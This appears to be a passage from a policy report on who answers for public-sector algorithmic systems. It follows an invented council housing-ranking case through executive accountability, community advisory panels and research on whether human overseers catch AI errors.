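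Under the government's rules on evidence to select committees, these owners have been expected since 2014 to explain their own decisions on major projects. Civil servants otherwise appear before committees on behalf of their ministers. An owner who performs badly can lose the role and face awkward questions in public, but there is no special legal penalty.

The role of senior responsible owner suits the purchase of a system better than its use, because the role ends with the project. The owner of the housing project might take another job in the second month, once the software is running and the project team has disbanded. The family doesn't discover the error until the fifth month. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public records of the algorithmic tools that government uses, helps a little by including an entry for the senior responsible owner. A council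 could go further and refuse to release the project's owner until a named executive has accepted the running system in writing.

### Personal duty in British finance

The most developed version of the executive's duty comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had trouble penalising senior bankers, who could blame a failure on a committee or another department. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later covered most other financial firms.

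A regulator must approve senior managers at such a firm before they take up their posts. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the person manages, and the firm must revise it when the job changes significantly. A bank must also keep a map of all these responsibilities, which makes gaps between them easier to spot. At the invented council, such a map would have settled in advance which department had to test the scanned letters.

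To hold a senior manager accountable for a firm's breach under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it left the burden of proof with the regulator. If the regulator proves all three points, it may fine the manager, censure her publicly or restrict her work.

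For the council, the test would be what the housing director did about a foreseeable problem. She could have tested the system on scanned letters, asked the supplier how the system handled unreadable pages, and had someone check a sample of the zero scores each month. She would have a good defence if she did all this and one letter was still missed, but a poor one if she relied instead on the supplier's assurance that the product worked.

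A similar case involved a bank's IT failure. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly, and had relied on a supplier's assurances about its readiness without checking them enough. The authority acted under a conduct rule with much the same standard of reasonable steps.

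Fines of this kind have been rare. In 2018 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, became the first senior manager to receive one under the regime, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The small number of cases could mean that managers now behave carefully or that regulators find the test hard to meet. The regime may still have helped managers decide who was responsible for what.

Its application to AI became a political question in 2026. Britain has no AI-specific regulations, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so existing rules have to cover AI. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, for practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the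 guidance to cover senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance that regulators expect from them. Managers can hardly know which steps are reasonable if nobody has told them how much checking an AI system needs.

The committee can only recommend this, because it has no power to impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW notes in *AI in financial services*. Some in the industry see little need for more rules. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* observes that new standards would overlap with the already extensive rules on senior managers and the treatment of consumers. The regulators' replies appeared in April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the replies use the FCA's 2024 AI Update to explain how the senior managers' rules apply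 to AI.

A council could quickly adopt the statement of responsibilities, but it would have more trouble setting up an equivalent of the financial regulator. Financial regulators have investigators and can fine a manager even if her own board would rather protect her. The invented council's committee has no investigators and cannot fine anyone.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania tested the idea in an unusual way in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella was to oversee public procurement, which has a long history of corruption, and Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025).

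The legal arrangement was more conventional than the announcement, because President Bajram Begaj's decree, which AI World quotes, made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The most powerful executive in the country therefore held the duty from the start. AI World also notes that Albania's constitutional provisions on appointing ministers do not mention an AI minister. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition objected to the prime minister's direct responsibility for Diella.

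Responsibility for Diella's functioning might mean that Rama must explain every tender it touches, or only that he must keep the software running. DW found no evidence that Diella had a true decision-making role. It quoted an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, who called Diella "just a chatbot" and said that nobody outside knew what data it used or who maintained it. If he is right, Rama had accepted responsibility for a system that was not yet making decisions.

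An opinion piece in European Western Balkans (2025) makes the harsher criticism that the AI minister extends Rama's own control over a state with captured institutions and no real opposition. On that view, making the prime minister responsible changes very little, because nobody can question or remove him. The piece is partisan in tone, but its logic applies well beyond Albania, because the strength of any executive's duty to answer depends on the strength of the forum that hears the answer.

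Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* describes lawsuits later filed over the system and corruption investigations involving its creators. No court appears to have ruled on whether the decree itself was lawful.

### Three objections to relying on the executive

The chief executive probably knows less about the ranking system than anyone else involved. He has never seen one of its lists and cannot explain how the software reads a letter. When the committee asks why the family scored zero, he will repeat what the director told him, which she heard from the supplier.

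He does not need to understand the software in detail, however. He needs to know whether anybody tested it on real documents and what happened to the complaints, and he can order people to find out. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the Treasury Committee also wanted guidance on how much senior managers should be expected to understand, so the question is unsettled even in finance. At the least, a rule should not reward ignorance, as the Canadian assessment tool does in a small way. It tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

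A more worrying problem is that the executive has the most reason to defend the system. He recommended buying it, perhaps publicly, and could lose his job if he admits that it misreads medical letters. A heavier penalty would make him more tempted to call the family's case an isolated error. Someone with less at stake, such as the housing officer, might admit the fault sooner.

The same fear can make him more careful before the purchase, so it makes sense to keep the penalty but have someone else establish the facts. For all but the lowest-impact systems, Canada's directive requires a review by a qualified expert, with at least a summary published before launch, although a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. M-25-21 requires an independent review of high-impact uses. Both reviews take place before the system has harmed anyone, so a council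 would also need someone who can report errors in month three directly to the councillors, as a finance officer reports a shortfall.

The executive may also answer in name only. He can tell the committee that he takes full responsibility, apologise to the family and keep both his post and the system. Elections are a weak check on this, because voters also judge a mayor on roads, taxes and schools, and one family's ranking will rarely change the result. Dismissal depends on councillors who may have voted to buy the system. A council cannot assume that an executive will be removed after a failure, although this sometimes happens, as the West Midlands chief constable's departure and the aftermath of Australia's Robodebt scheme help to show.

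A chief executive with specific duties will find it harder to give an empty answer. He commits to nothing by saying "I take responsibility", but if he signs a statement that staff tested the system on 200 scanned letters, that statement is either true or false. A council could require him to renew the statement every year, publish it, and report how many families moved up the list after a correction. He would then have to answer to people who could tell whether the figures were plausible. However, councillors from his own side may not press him hard, and the tenants affected by the rankings have no seat on the committee.

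## The case for a community body that convenes but does not decide

A tenant who has sent the council a dim phone photo of a hospital letter might have asked what the ranking system does with a page it cannot read, but nobody asked for her opinion. The procurement team met the supplier, the councillors met the director, and perhaps none of them had ever applied for a council home.

A convening body would let that tenant speak before the councillors decided. Its supporters argue that affected people see failures that staff miss, and that a decision gains legitimacy when those people have been heard. They add that voters still know whom to remove, because the decision stays with an officeholder.

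### What outsiders notice

In San Diego, residents discovered that a project to replace the city's streetlights had also installed cameras and microphones. According to GovTech's *Does Your City Need a Local Privacy Commission?*, the city wanted the data for traffic management and some police investigations. Critics feared that the surveillance would encourage over-policing in communities of colour, and the sensors were eventually switched off. The city has since created a privacy board to advise on such purchases in advance.

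A case from English policing shows what an outsider can add in a meeting. The Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who sets the local force's budget and strategy and holds its chief constable to account, has an advisory panel on AI ethics. In April 2026 the panel discussed live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Panel member Tiggey May asked about putting victims or witnesses on the list. Officers might then approach a victim in the street while she was with the perpetrator, who did not know the police were involved. The chief superintendent replied that the force had never used the cameras this way and would need an exceptionally strong reason to do so. He agreed to put the reasoning into officers' briefings.

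He might have thought of the danger without her. Still, Northumbria University, reporting on a study of an ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police, quotes an officer who "had my eyes opened" by attending. That is one officer's impression, and an officer can learn from a committee without changing a decision because of it.

Staff can also learn before the panel meets. Oakland's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, told GovTech that writing an impact statement for the city's privacy commission teaches every staff member who does it. The housing director would have to find out how the system treats a bad scan before she could describe it in such a statement.

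The police examples support involving outsiders in general more than involving affected people. A research ethics specialist can spot a danger to victims, but she may have no experience of, for example, waiting for a council home. San Diego is better evidence for involving affected people, although its residents noticed the cameras without any formal body.

### A hearing for the family, a decision by the councillors

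If the council can show that tenants argued in public about how much a child's illness should count, and that councillors answered them before settling the weights, the family has a reason to treat the rule as more than a supplier's default setting. The family may still not accept its place on the list, and it might have chosen a different rule.

A hearing need not produce agreement. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, describes studies in which Montréal residents rated images of streets. In one, 28 residents gave interviews, completed rating exercises and talked in small groups. Structured discussion brought people closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained. Agreement was generally higher on visible features than on social questions such as whether a street felt inclusive. Mushkani concludes that cities should document such disagreement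 instead of treating it as noise. The groups were small and rated streets, not people, so the results may not carry over to housing lists. Even so, a tenants' panel would be wise to publish its minority view alongside its advice.

The argument about removal is that, after a failure, voters can remove councillors but not the tenants' panel. If the panel had voted to buy the system, councillors could say that the tenants chose it, and a volunteer who resigned from the panel would lose little. If the councillors decide, voters can remove the people who made the decision.

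Published advice can even make it harder for councillors to plead ignorance, an excuse Thompson already treats strictly. Councillors who received a written warning about scanned letters knew about the problem, and anyone can look up the date they learned of it.

### Oakland's rules

Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after the public learned that a surveillance project meant for the port and airport had expanded to cover the whole city. A temporary committee on the project recommended a permanent body. Brian Hofer, who later chaired the commission, said the committee's members had realised by their second meeting that new technologies would keep coming.

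The commission covers surveillance technology and the handling of residents' data, which includes many AI systems but would not obviously include a housing list. Any department that wants to buy such a technology, or change how it uses one, must first submit an impact statement and a use policy. The commission reviews the policy and, according to DeVries, approves it. The policy then goes to the city council, and staff may buy or use the technology only after the council approves it. Without the rule on changed uses, a department could buy a camera to count traffic and later use it to watch pedestrians.

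GovTech reported that six years after its launch, the commission had nine unpaid members, none of whom could be an elected official. The bylaws require backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and privacy, government openness, law enforcement and technology security. Hofer defends the emphasis on expertise, arguing that residents can describe a bad encounter with the police but may not know which safeguards to ask for.

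San Francisco's board consisted mostly of government officials, with two members of the public. In 2014, Seattle convened volunteers for only three meetings to help write privacy principles. Its chief privacy officer believed that the short commitment attracted people from major organisations who could not have served for longer. But such a short-lived group cannot review purchases proposed after it disbands.

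Oakland's commission cannot compel a department to cooperate. Its members also lack clearance for criminal databases, so they have to accept police figures without being able to check them. Hofer and his organisation, Secure Justice, went to court, alleging that the police had kept number-plate data for too long, failed to carry out required audits and misreported how often the technology helped investigations. DeVries told GovTech that newer staff had misunderstood the policies and that the auditing software had become outdated. Either way, the commission lacked information it needed to judge whether the technology's benefits justified the loss of privacy. Hofer wants an inspector general to audit on the commission's behalf and a lawyer to help enforce the departments' obligations.

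### Cambridgeshire's new panel

In August 2026 Darryl Preston, the police and crime commissioner for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, invited people to join the area's first advisory panel on police AI. The panel will give independent advice, and his office will record its feedback and monitor any actions, according to his announcement, *Do you want to influence how AI is used to keep communities safe*. He left the terms of reference in draft so that members could help write them.

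The invitation was for "a diverse group of professionals" and listed six areas of expertise. Five were professional fields such as data science, law and policing, and the sixth was community and public interest perspectives. Depending on whom Preston appoints, the panel could be much closer to a board of experts than to an assembly of residents. It would then fit the argument about outsiders better than the one about giving affected people a hearing.

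The force seems to have started using facial recognition and AI crime reporting before the AI panel met. In September it defended its first use of facial recognition after scanning 56,000 faces in Peterborough, as Elworthy reported in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (2026). A week later, Elworthy's *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system* (2026) described a pilot that lets residents report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI system. According to Cambs News, the force promised that an ethics panel and the commissioner would scrutinise facial recognition. It may have meant a different panel. By mid-November the commissioner's office had reported that the AI panel had met, and Elworthy's *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (2026) presented it as a response to concerns about transparency, fairness and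 public trust. Members can still advise on whether to extend these uses, but it is too late for them to advise on starting them.

The panel's advice is also further removed from the final decision than advice to a council. The Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Community Scrutiny Panel Terms of Reference* (2025) describes his statutory duty to hold the chief constable to account, but commissioners do not run police operations. The panel advises Preston, who must then persuade the chief constable. Voters can remove the commissioner, but the chief constable decides where to send the cameras.

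The government plans to replace police and crime commissioners with elected mayors or local policing boards by 2028, according to techUK's *Policing enters a new era*. Voters would still have one person to blame if a mayor took over the panel, but it would be less clear whom to blame if a board did.

### From referral to reply

The Bedfordshire panel has been running longer, and an officer from the Cambridgeshire commissioner's office attended one of its meetings in 2026. The panel's minutes show how a proposal moves through such a body.

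The force refers a system to the panel on a submission form, which the force's own governance board sees first. The form now includes a checklist of internal steps, such as legal approval and a data protection impact assessment. At the meeting, members question officers and agree a grade for each of nine criteria, including necessity, fairness, human oversight and community engagement. The commissioner's office logs the grades and any conditions. The panel then makes recommendations to the commissioner. The Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Terms of Reference Artificial Intelligence Advisory Ethics Panel* requires him to brief the chief constable, who should take the panel's views into account.

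Evidence has been the weak point. In April the commissioner's staff withheld some documents because they were sensitive and the members had no security vetting. The panel accepted written confirmation that the force had completed its checks instead. It gave one system a 5 for fairness, the highest grade it awarded that day, although the chair had noted earlier in the meeting that members had no documents on bias testing. The published minutes leave out officers' answers to the panel's questions, though those answers may have been good. Residents can read that the chair asked whether the force had considered alternatives without AI, but not the reply.

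The panel was more cautious about live facial recognition. By the April meeting the force had deployed it 39 times and made 771,630 scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people. Officers reported 121 correct alerts and no false ones. Members still declined to grade the system until they had better evidence that the force had completed its legal and other checks. They later scheduled a formal submission for October, thirteen months after the first deployment, although the panel's terms call for consultation before a system goes into use.

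For the housing list, the director would refer the ranking system to a tenants' panel before signing the contract, because a later objection would cost the council money. The supplier would provide its test results, including those on poor scans. Applicants and housing officers would give evidence at an open meeting, and the panel would publish its advice. The councillors would then decide and reply in writing, perhaps with a duty to explain any departure from the advice. The supplier might want to keep its scoring method secret, as the Bedfordshire force did with its documents, so the council would have to require disclosure in the tender.

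### Where advice stands on Arnstein's ladder

Community bodies that convene but do not decide do poorly on the best-known test of citizen participation, Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein, who had worked on it in American federal housing programmes, defined participation as power and ranked eight ways of involving citizens by how much power each gave them.

Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" puts manipulation and therapy on the lowest rungs, where officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and she calls all three tokenism. Citizens gain real power only on the top rungs of partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Under placation, the fifth rung, members may advise but officials keep the right to decide, so a body that convenes but does not decide can rank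 no higher than this, however well it works.

Arnstein's ladder measures only who controls the decision, so a panel whose advice councillors debate in public sits on the same rung as one whose advice they ignore. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies, since neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc with shared interests. But it is still a good warning against calling a consultation a transfer of power.

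A more recent argument for collective control of AI does not rely on the ladder. In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Bogiatzis-Gibbons argued that holding individuals to account leaves some failures untouched, partly because the fault may lie in a system's effect across many cases, while people can usually appeal only single decisions. In the case of the zero score, an officer reviewing the family's complaint would see one misread letter, but a panel that examined a year of rankings might find that families who send photographs are ranked lower.

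Bogiatzis-Gibbons also objects to leaving the larger choices to professionals. Technical standards and ethics codes rarely address whether AI belongs in a service such as child protection at all. He proposes a weaker and a stronger form of democratic control. The weaker form covers only the state's own AI and requires transparency, valid laws and supervision by an authority independent of the executive. He takes the idea of independent supervision from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to supervise officials. The stronger form would cover all AI, through institutions such as citizens' assemblies.

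His argument only partly supports a convening body. An advisory panel can ask whether the council should use a machine to rank families, a question that a technical standard cannot cover. But the weaker form of his argument requires supervision, and a panel that accepts the force's word that it has legal approval is hardly supervising the force.

Mushkani tries to give residents' groups a firmer place in city government by making "deliberative cells" the basic unit of oversight for AI in public space. His design covers who sits on a cell, how its meetings fit the municipal calendar, how its concerns reach someone with authority to decide, and what recourse people have. He adds checkpoints from a system's first design to its maintenance, and procurement rules that can send the system back for renewed approval. The link to procurement is the most useful part for a council. If a contract expires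 unless the council renews it, the tenants' panel has a date by which someone must read its advice. The thesis presents the cells as a design, and its studies of street images cannot show how well they would work.

### Why some communities want to decide

Some people take Arnstein's complaint further and demand that a community control the systems that affect it. Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, found that the outside bodies around the Metropolitan Police can recommend but "rarely compel or halt", according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*. She wants legislation and an independent regulator, while others want the community itself to hold the power.

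Indigenous peoples have made the fullest version of this claim, which concerns data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples govern data about their people, lands and cultures, including who may collect it and for what purpose. An invitation to comment on someone else's plan would fall well short of that. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition for the Māori language while keeping control of the recordings behind it.

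The claim is persuasive because these peoples have their own institutions and rights that do not come from the agency collecting the data, and because outsiders have long taken their knowledge and returned little. A housing list lacks most of these features. Its applicants are strangers competing for the same homes. If the council gave sitting tenants control of the ranking, people who already have homes would set the rules for people who don't. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts the principle that people affected by an activity should control it, but concedes that it is hard to say who is affected and by how much.

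A community can decide for itself when its members are the people who live with the result. Wikipedia's editors, for example, approve and block the bots that work on their pages. When many groups have opposed interests, the elected council that serves them has a better claim to decide, provided it listens. A council could also divide the power by letting a Traveller community decide whether the system may use data about its sites, while councillors keep control of the allocation policy.

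Control may also be of little use without money. Arnstein noted the criticism that officials could give residents authority over a programme but too small a budget to run it. Tenants who could veto the ranking system but could not afford a specialist to test it would have to decide without knowing how well it works.

### Who has time to serve

The opposite complaint is that even advice gives too much influence to people nobody elected. Hofer told GovTech that he can do the commission's unpaid work because he has no children and controls his own schedule. He said people without much free time probably cannot join, so the commission does not reflect the city. The couple in the damp room, with a sick child and perhaps two jobs, would be among the last to volunteer. Electing the members would give them a mandate but exclude anyone who cannot afford a campaign.

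Selection by lot avoids both problems, because members don't need to campaign or have connections in the town hall. The council would write to a random sample of residents and, from those who accept, draw a panel that matches the town by age, income and type of housing. The people who accept may still differ from those who decline, and matching can only partly correct for this.

A small random panel can easily miss the people most affected. If one household in twenty is waiting for a council home, a panel of twelve drawn from the whole town has about a 54% chance of including none of them. The council should therefore fill some of the seats from the waiting list.

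Paying members would help people to accept a place. If each of the twelve members attended six meetings a year and spent seven hours on each, including the reading, the total would be 504 hours, which would cost £7,560 a year at £15 an hour. The council would also have to check that the fees did not reduce anyone's benefits. Hofer sees an advantage in unpaid members, who may be more willing to push back against the city. A fixed fee that no department can withdraw should remove most of that worry. Jurors, for example, can take an allowance from the state and still acquit the person it prosecutes.

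Few residents drawn by lot will understand machine learning, so they will depend on expert witnesses. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that experts can capture a deliberative body unless it hears from competing experts. If the supplier's engineer were the only witness, for example, the panel would hear only the supplier's account of the system.

Neither choosing members by lot nor paying them addresses the other half of the complaint, that elected leaders can use the panel to avoid responsibility. A council leader who wants to buy the system can say that residents supported it, and one who fears the choice can wait for another round of advice. Staff may also misunderstand the panel's role. At a Bedfordshire meeting, a police information security officer asked whether the panel authorised systems, and the commissioner's official explained that it only advised. Yet at the same meeting the chair referred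 to "approvals" when suggesting a log of the conditions attached to them.

The remedy is to record the decision separately, naming the office that made it and the deadline for making it. Some places may not need a panel at all. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts told GovTech that councillors in Somerville and Cambridge had attended to privacy and involved voters without one. Crockford thought it essential that councillors take the process seriously, and a panel cannot make them do so.

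### What the body itself answers for

Suppose the tenants' panel had reviewed the ranking system, praised its accuracy and never asked about unreadable pages. The councillors would still answer for buying the system on that advice. But the panel's mistake would have helped put the family near the bottom of the list, and someone should be able to ask the members about it.

Members of Bedfordshire's facial recognition subgroup must declare conflicts of interest, and the terms provide for an annual review of the panel's effectiveness. A member of the main panel declared a small shareholding in Palantir, a supplier to the force, and the chair had it recorded. These rules deal with improper conduct better than with poor advice. The commissioner, who receives the main panel's advice, also appoints its chair.

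Making the members answer for the harm itself would be unfair, because they could not order a test or stop the list. It would turn volunteers into a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they could not control. They did control whom they heard, what they asked, and whether they published their doubts, so they can reasonably answer for those choices. They could do so at a yearly public meeting where applicants are free to question them.

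The question of consequences remains. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best when citizen leaders answered to an organised community, which could presumably replace them. A tenants' association can recall a representative who failed to ask about the scans. Residents drawn by lot don't answer to a community of this kind, and their term may end before anyone finds the misread letter. It is unclear what they would answer to the family for, or who could make them come back to do it.

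## Whether one person can oversee an AI system in practice

The case for a named person assumes that the housing officer has a fair chance of noticing the family's zero. If she has almost no chance, the council can still name her and she can still explain herself afterwards, but her Friday check does little for the households on the list. Researchers disagree about how often people in her position succeed and why they fail.

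### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
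- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, so she must be alert and free to act.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The housing officer formally has causal power because she can hold back Friday's list. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and her power to hold back the list would be one if a manager routinely released it anyway. She lacks epistemic access if her screen shows the ranking but not the hospital letter. It is enough for her to see that the letter describes a lung condition and the score is zero; she doesn't need to know how the software reads a page. Self-control is harder to keep up over 400 similar cases. Her intentions may also conflict if her manager judges her on how fast she fills empty homes.

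On this account, the first three conditions also determine whether a person is morally responsible. An officer who never saw the letter was therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even if her name was on a form. She may still owe the family an explanation in Kiener's sense. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, than those who had one.

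Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on the four conditions but judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. They turn the conditions into practical questions about whether the overseer receives the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly, and whether she can then act, and do so in the time available. They also distinguish levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. Above that, she detects its errors, and at the highest, she and the system together do better than either would alone.

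The 2026 framework also divides the work among more people. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, as the housing officer does. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system or how staff use it. Compliance oversight means enforcing the law and the contract. One person may fill several of these roles, but few housing officers could retrain a model or enforce a contract.

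Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The exercise did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

### A Friday in numbers

Suppose that 5% of the 400 weekly rankings, or 20, are wrong, and that the system scores each application only once. The officer draws 100 applications at random, which gives her four and a half minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. On average, her sample contains five of the 20 errors. If she notices half of those, she catches two or three, and 17 or 18 go uncorrected. There is a one-in-eight chance that she will correct the family's ranking. In about one week in fifteen, she will catch no errors.

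She could instead spend 67 seconds on each of the 400 applications. That would be better only if she still noticed more than one in eight of the errors at that speed.

The table compares other ways of organising the work, using invented figures. The targeted check assumes that some rule picks out 100 suspicious applications containing 15 of the 20 errors. The appeal route assumes that one in five of the remaining wrongly ranked households appeals, and that the council corrects four in five of those rankings.

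| Arrangement | Officer hours | Errors in the sample | Share noticed | Errors corrected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 7.5 | 5 | half | 2.5 |
| Random 100, twice the time for each | 15 | 5 | four-fifths | 4 |
| Random 200, with a second officer | 15 | 10 | half | 5 |
| Targeted 100 | 7.5 | 15 | half | 7.5 |
| Targeted 100, plus appeals | 7.5, plus the appeals | 15 | half | 9.5 |

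On these assumptions, choosing the right applications for the officer to review helps more than doubling the review hours. Sterz and colleagues also list preselection among the things that can help an overseer. But if the council sends the officer only the cases where the system reports low confidence, it may miss the family, because software that treats an unreadable page as the absence of illness can report high confidence in its score of zero. Flagging every application with a hospital letter and a zero for medical need is a cruder rule, but it would work better here. Someone who has read a lot of applications is most likely to think of it.

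People can appeal only if they know that something went wrong, and the family did not know for five months. A household that the system ranks too high has no reason to appeal, even though the error may deprive another household of a home.

None of these arrangements stops the errors from recurring. If eight of the 20 weekly errors come from bad scans, changing how the system handles those scans would remove more errors each week than the targeted check does. The officer can report the problem, but the supplier has to fix it. A council employee told Lyu and colleagues that councils are "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because they can send feedback but have no guarantee of a timely response.

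### Automation bias and the opposite error

It may be too optimistic to assume that the officer notices half of the errors in front of her. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the officer does nothing because the system gave no warning, so she never opens the hospital letter. In an error of commission, she follows the system against the evidence, reading the letter but leaving the zero in place.

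Sterz and colleagues explain that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to spend one's attention on something else, so it needn't be a sign of laziness. In a random sample of 100, the officer finds that the system was right 95 times. If the supplier cut the error rate to 1%, her weekly sample would contain one error on average, and she would notice one every two weeks. After enough Fridays without noticing an error, she may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. The score can also influence her reading, since people who see a number first tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

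The opposite error is to override a correct output. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion when people discount a system's advice even though it would help them. If the officer catches 2.5 errors in her sample but wrongly changes three of the 95 correct rankings, the list is slightly worse than if she had not reviewed it. A council that counts only the errors she catches would not notice this.

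Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on judges and risk scores, *Man and Machine*, helps to explain why a person's override can improve or worsen a decision. They point out that a judge can see facts that are not in any database, such as a defendant's remorse, but can also be swayed by irrelevant things, including his own fatigue. Similarly, the housing officer might learn on the telephone that the child is back in hospital, but she might also warm to applicants who are polite.

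### What reviews and experiments found

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of the overseer's role. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding required oversight to be "meaningful". He then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms.

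Green concluded that the vast majority of this research shows people cannot reliably do what the policies require. In one of his examples, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Of the usual remedies, explanations of a system's output sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

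Green's review shows convincingly that the policies rarely cited evidence that oversight worked. It is less useful for predicting what would happen in a particular case, because it interprets studies of very different tasks without combining them into a single estimate. A council therefore cannot take an expected error rate from it. In a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act, Walter (2023) argued from similar evidence that people should monitor AI only where someone has shown that human monitoring prevents harm in that specific case.

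In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals for a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The study began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of system to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" kind left both out.

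Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Some decided alone, some with advice from a fair system and some with advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic system favoured men and Germans, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians despite the warning.

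Yet the same people ignored much of the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This is a problem for a council because the overseers adopted some of a system's prejudice while disregarding much of its useful information.

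The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for the choices it tested. However, adding up numbers only loosely resembles a real job, and choosing between two strangers differs from checking a finished list. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, the researchers found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An employer can unintentionally give its overseers what Sterz and colleagues would call unfitting intentions.

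### How often officials override a score

Staff who have the power to overrule a system may rarely use it. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups from 24 pieces of data, and the group determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

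The clerks accepted the profiling even though 44% of local job centres told an official evaluation that it was useless in their daily work. The government decided to abolish the profiling by the end of 2019, after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

The recorded rate also missed some of what the clerks did. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. These workarounds may have helped individual jobseekers, but they also left managers with figures that made the system look more accurate than the clerks thought it was.

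Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Their review was not exhaustive, and they say there is little evidence on when an override makes a decision better or worse. Green is more pessimistic, citing several US jurisdictions where judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people.

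Some overrides are hard to classify as mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in college admissions, describes what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. The judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. But a judge may believe that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance even if he is likely to reoffend, and a risk score cannot show whether the judge is right about that.

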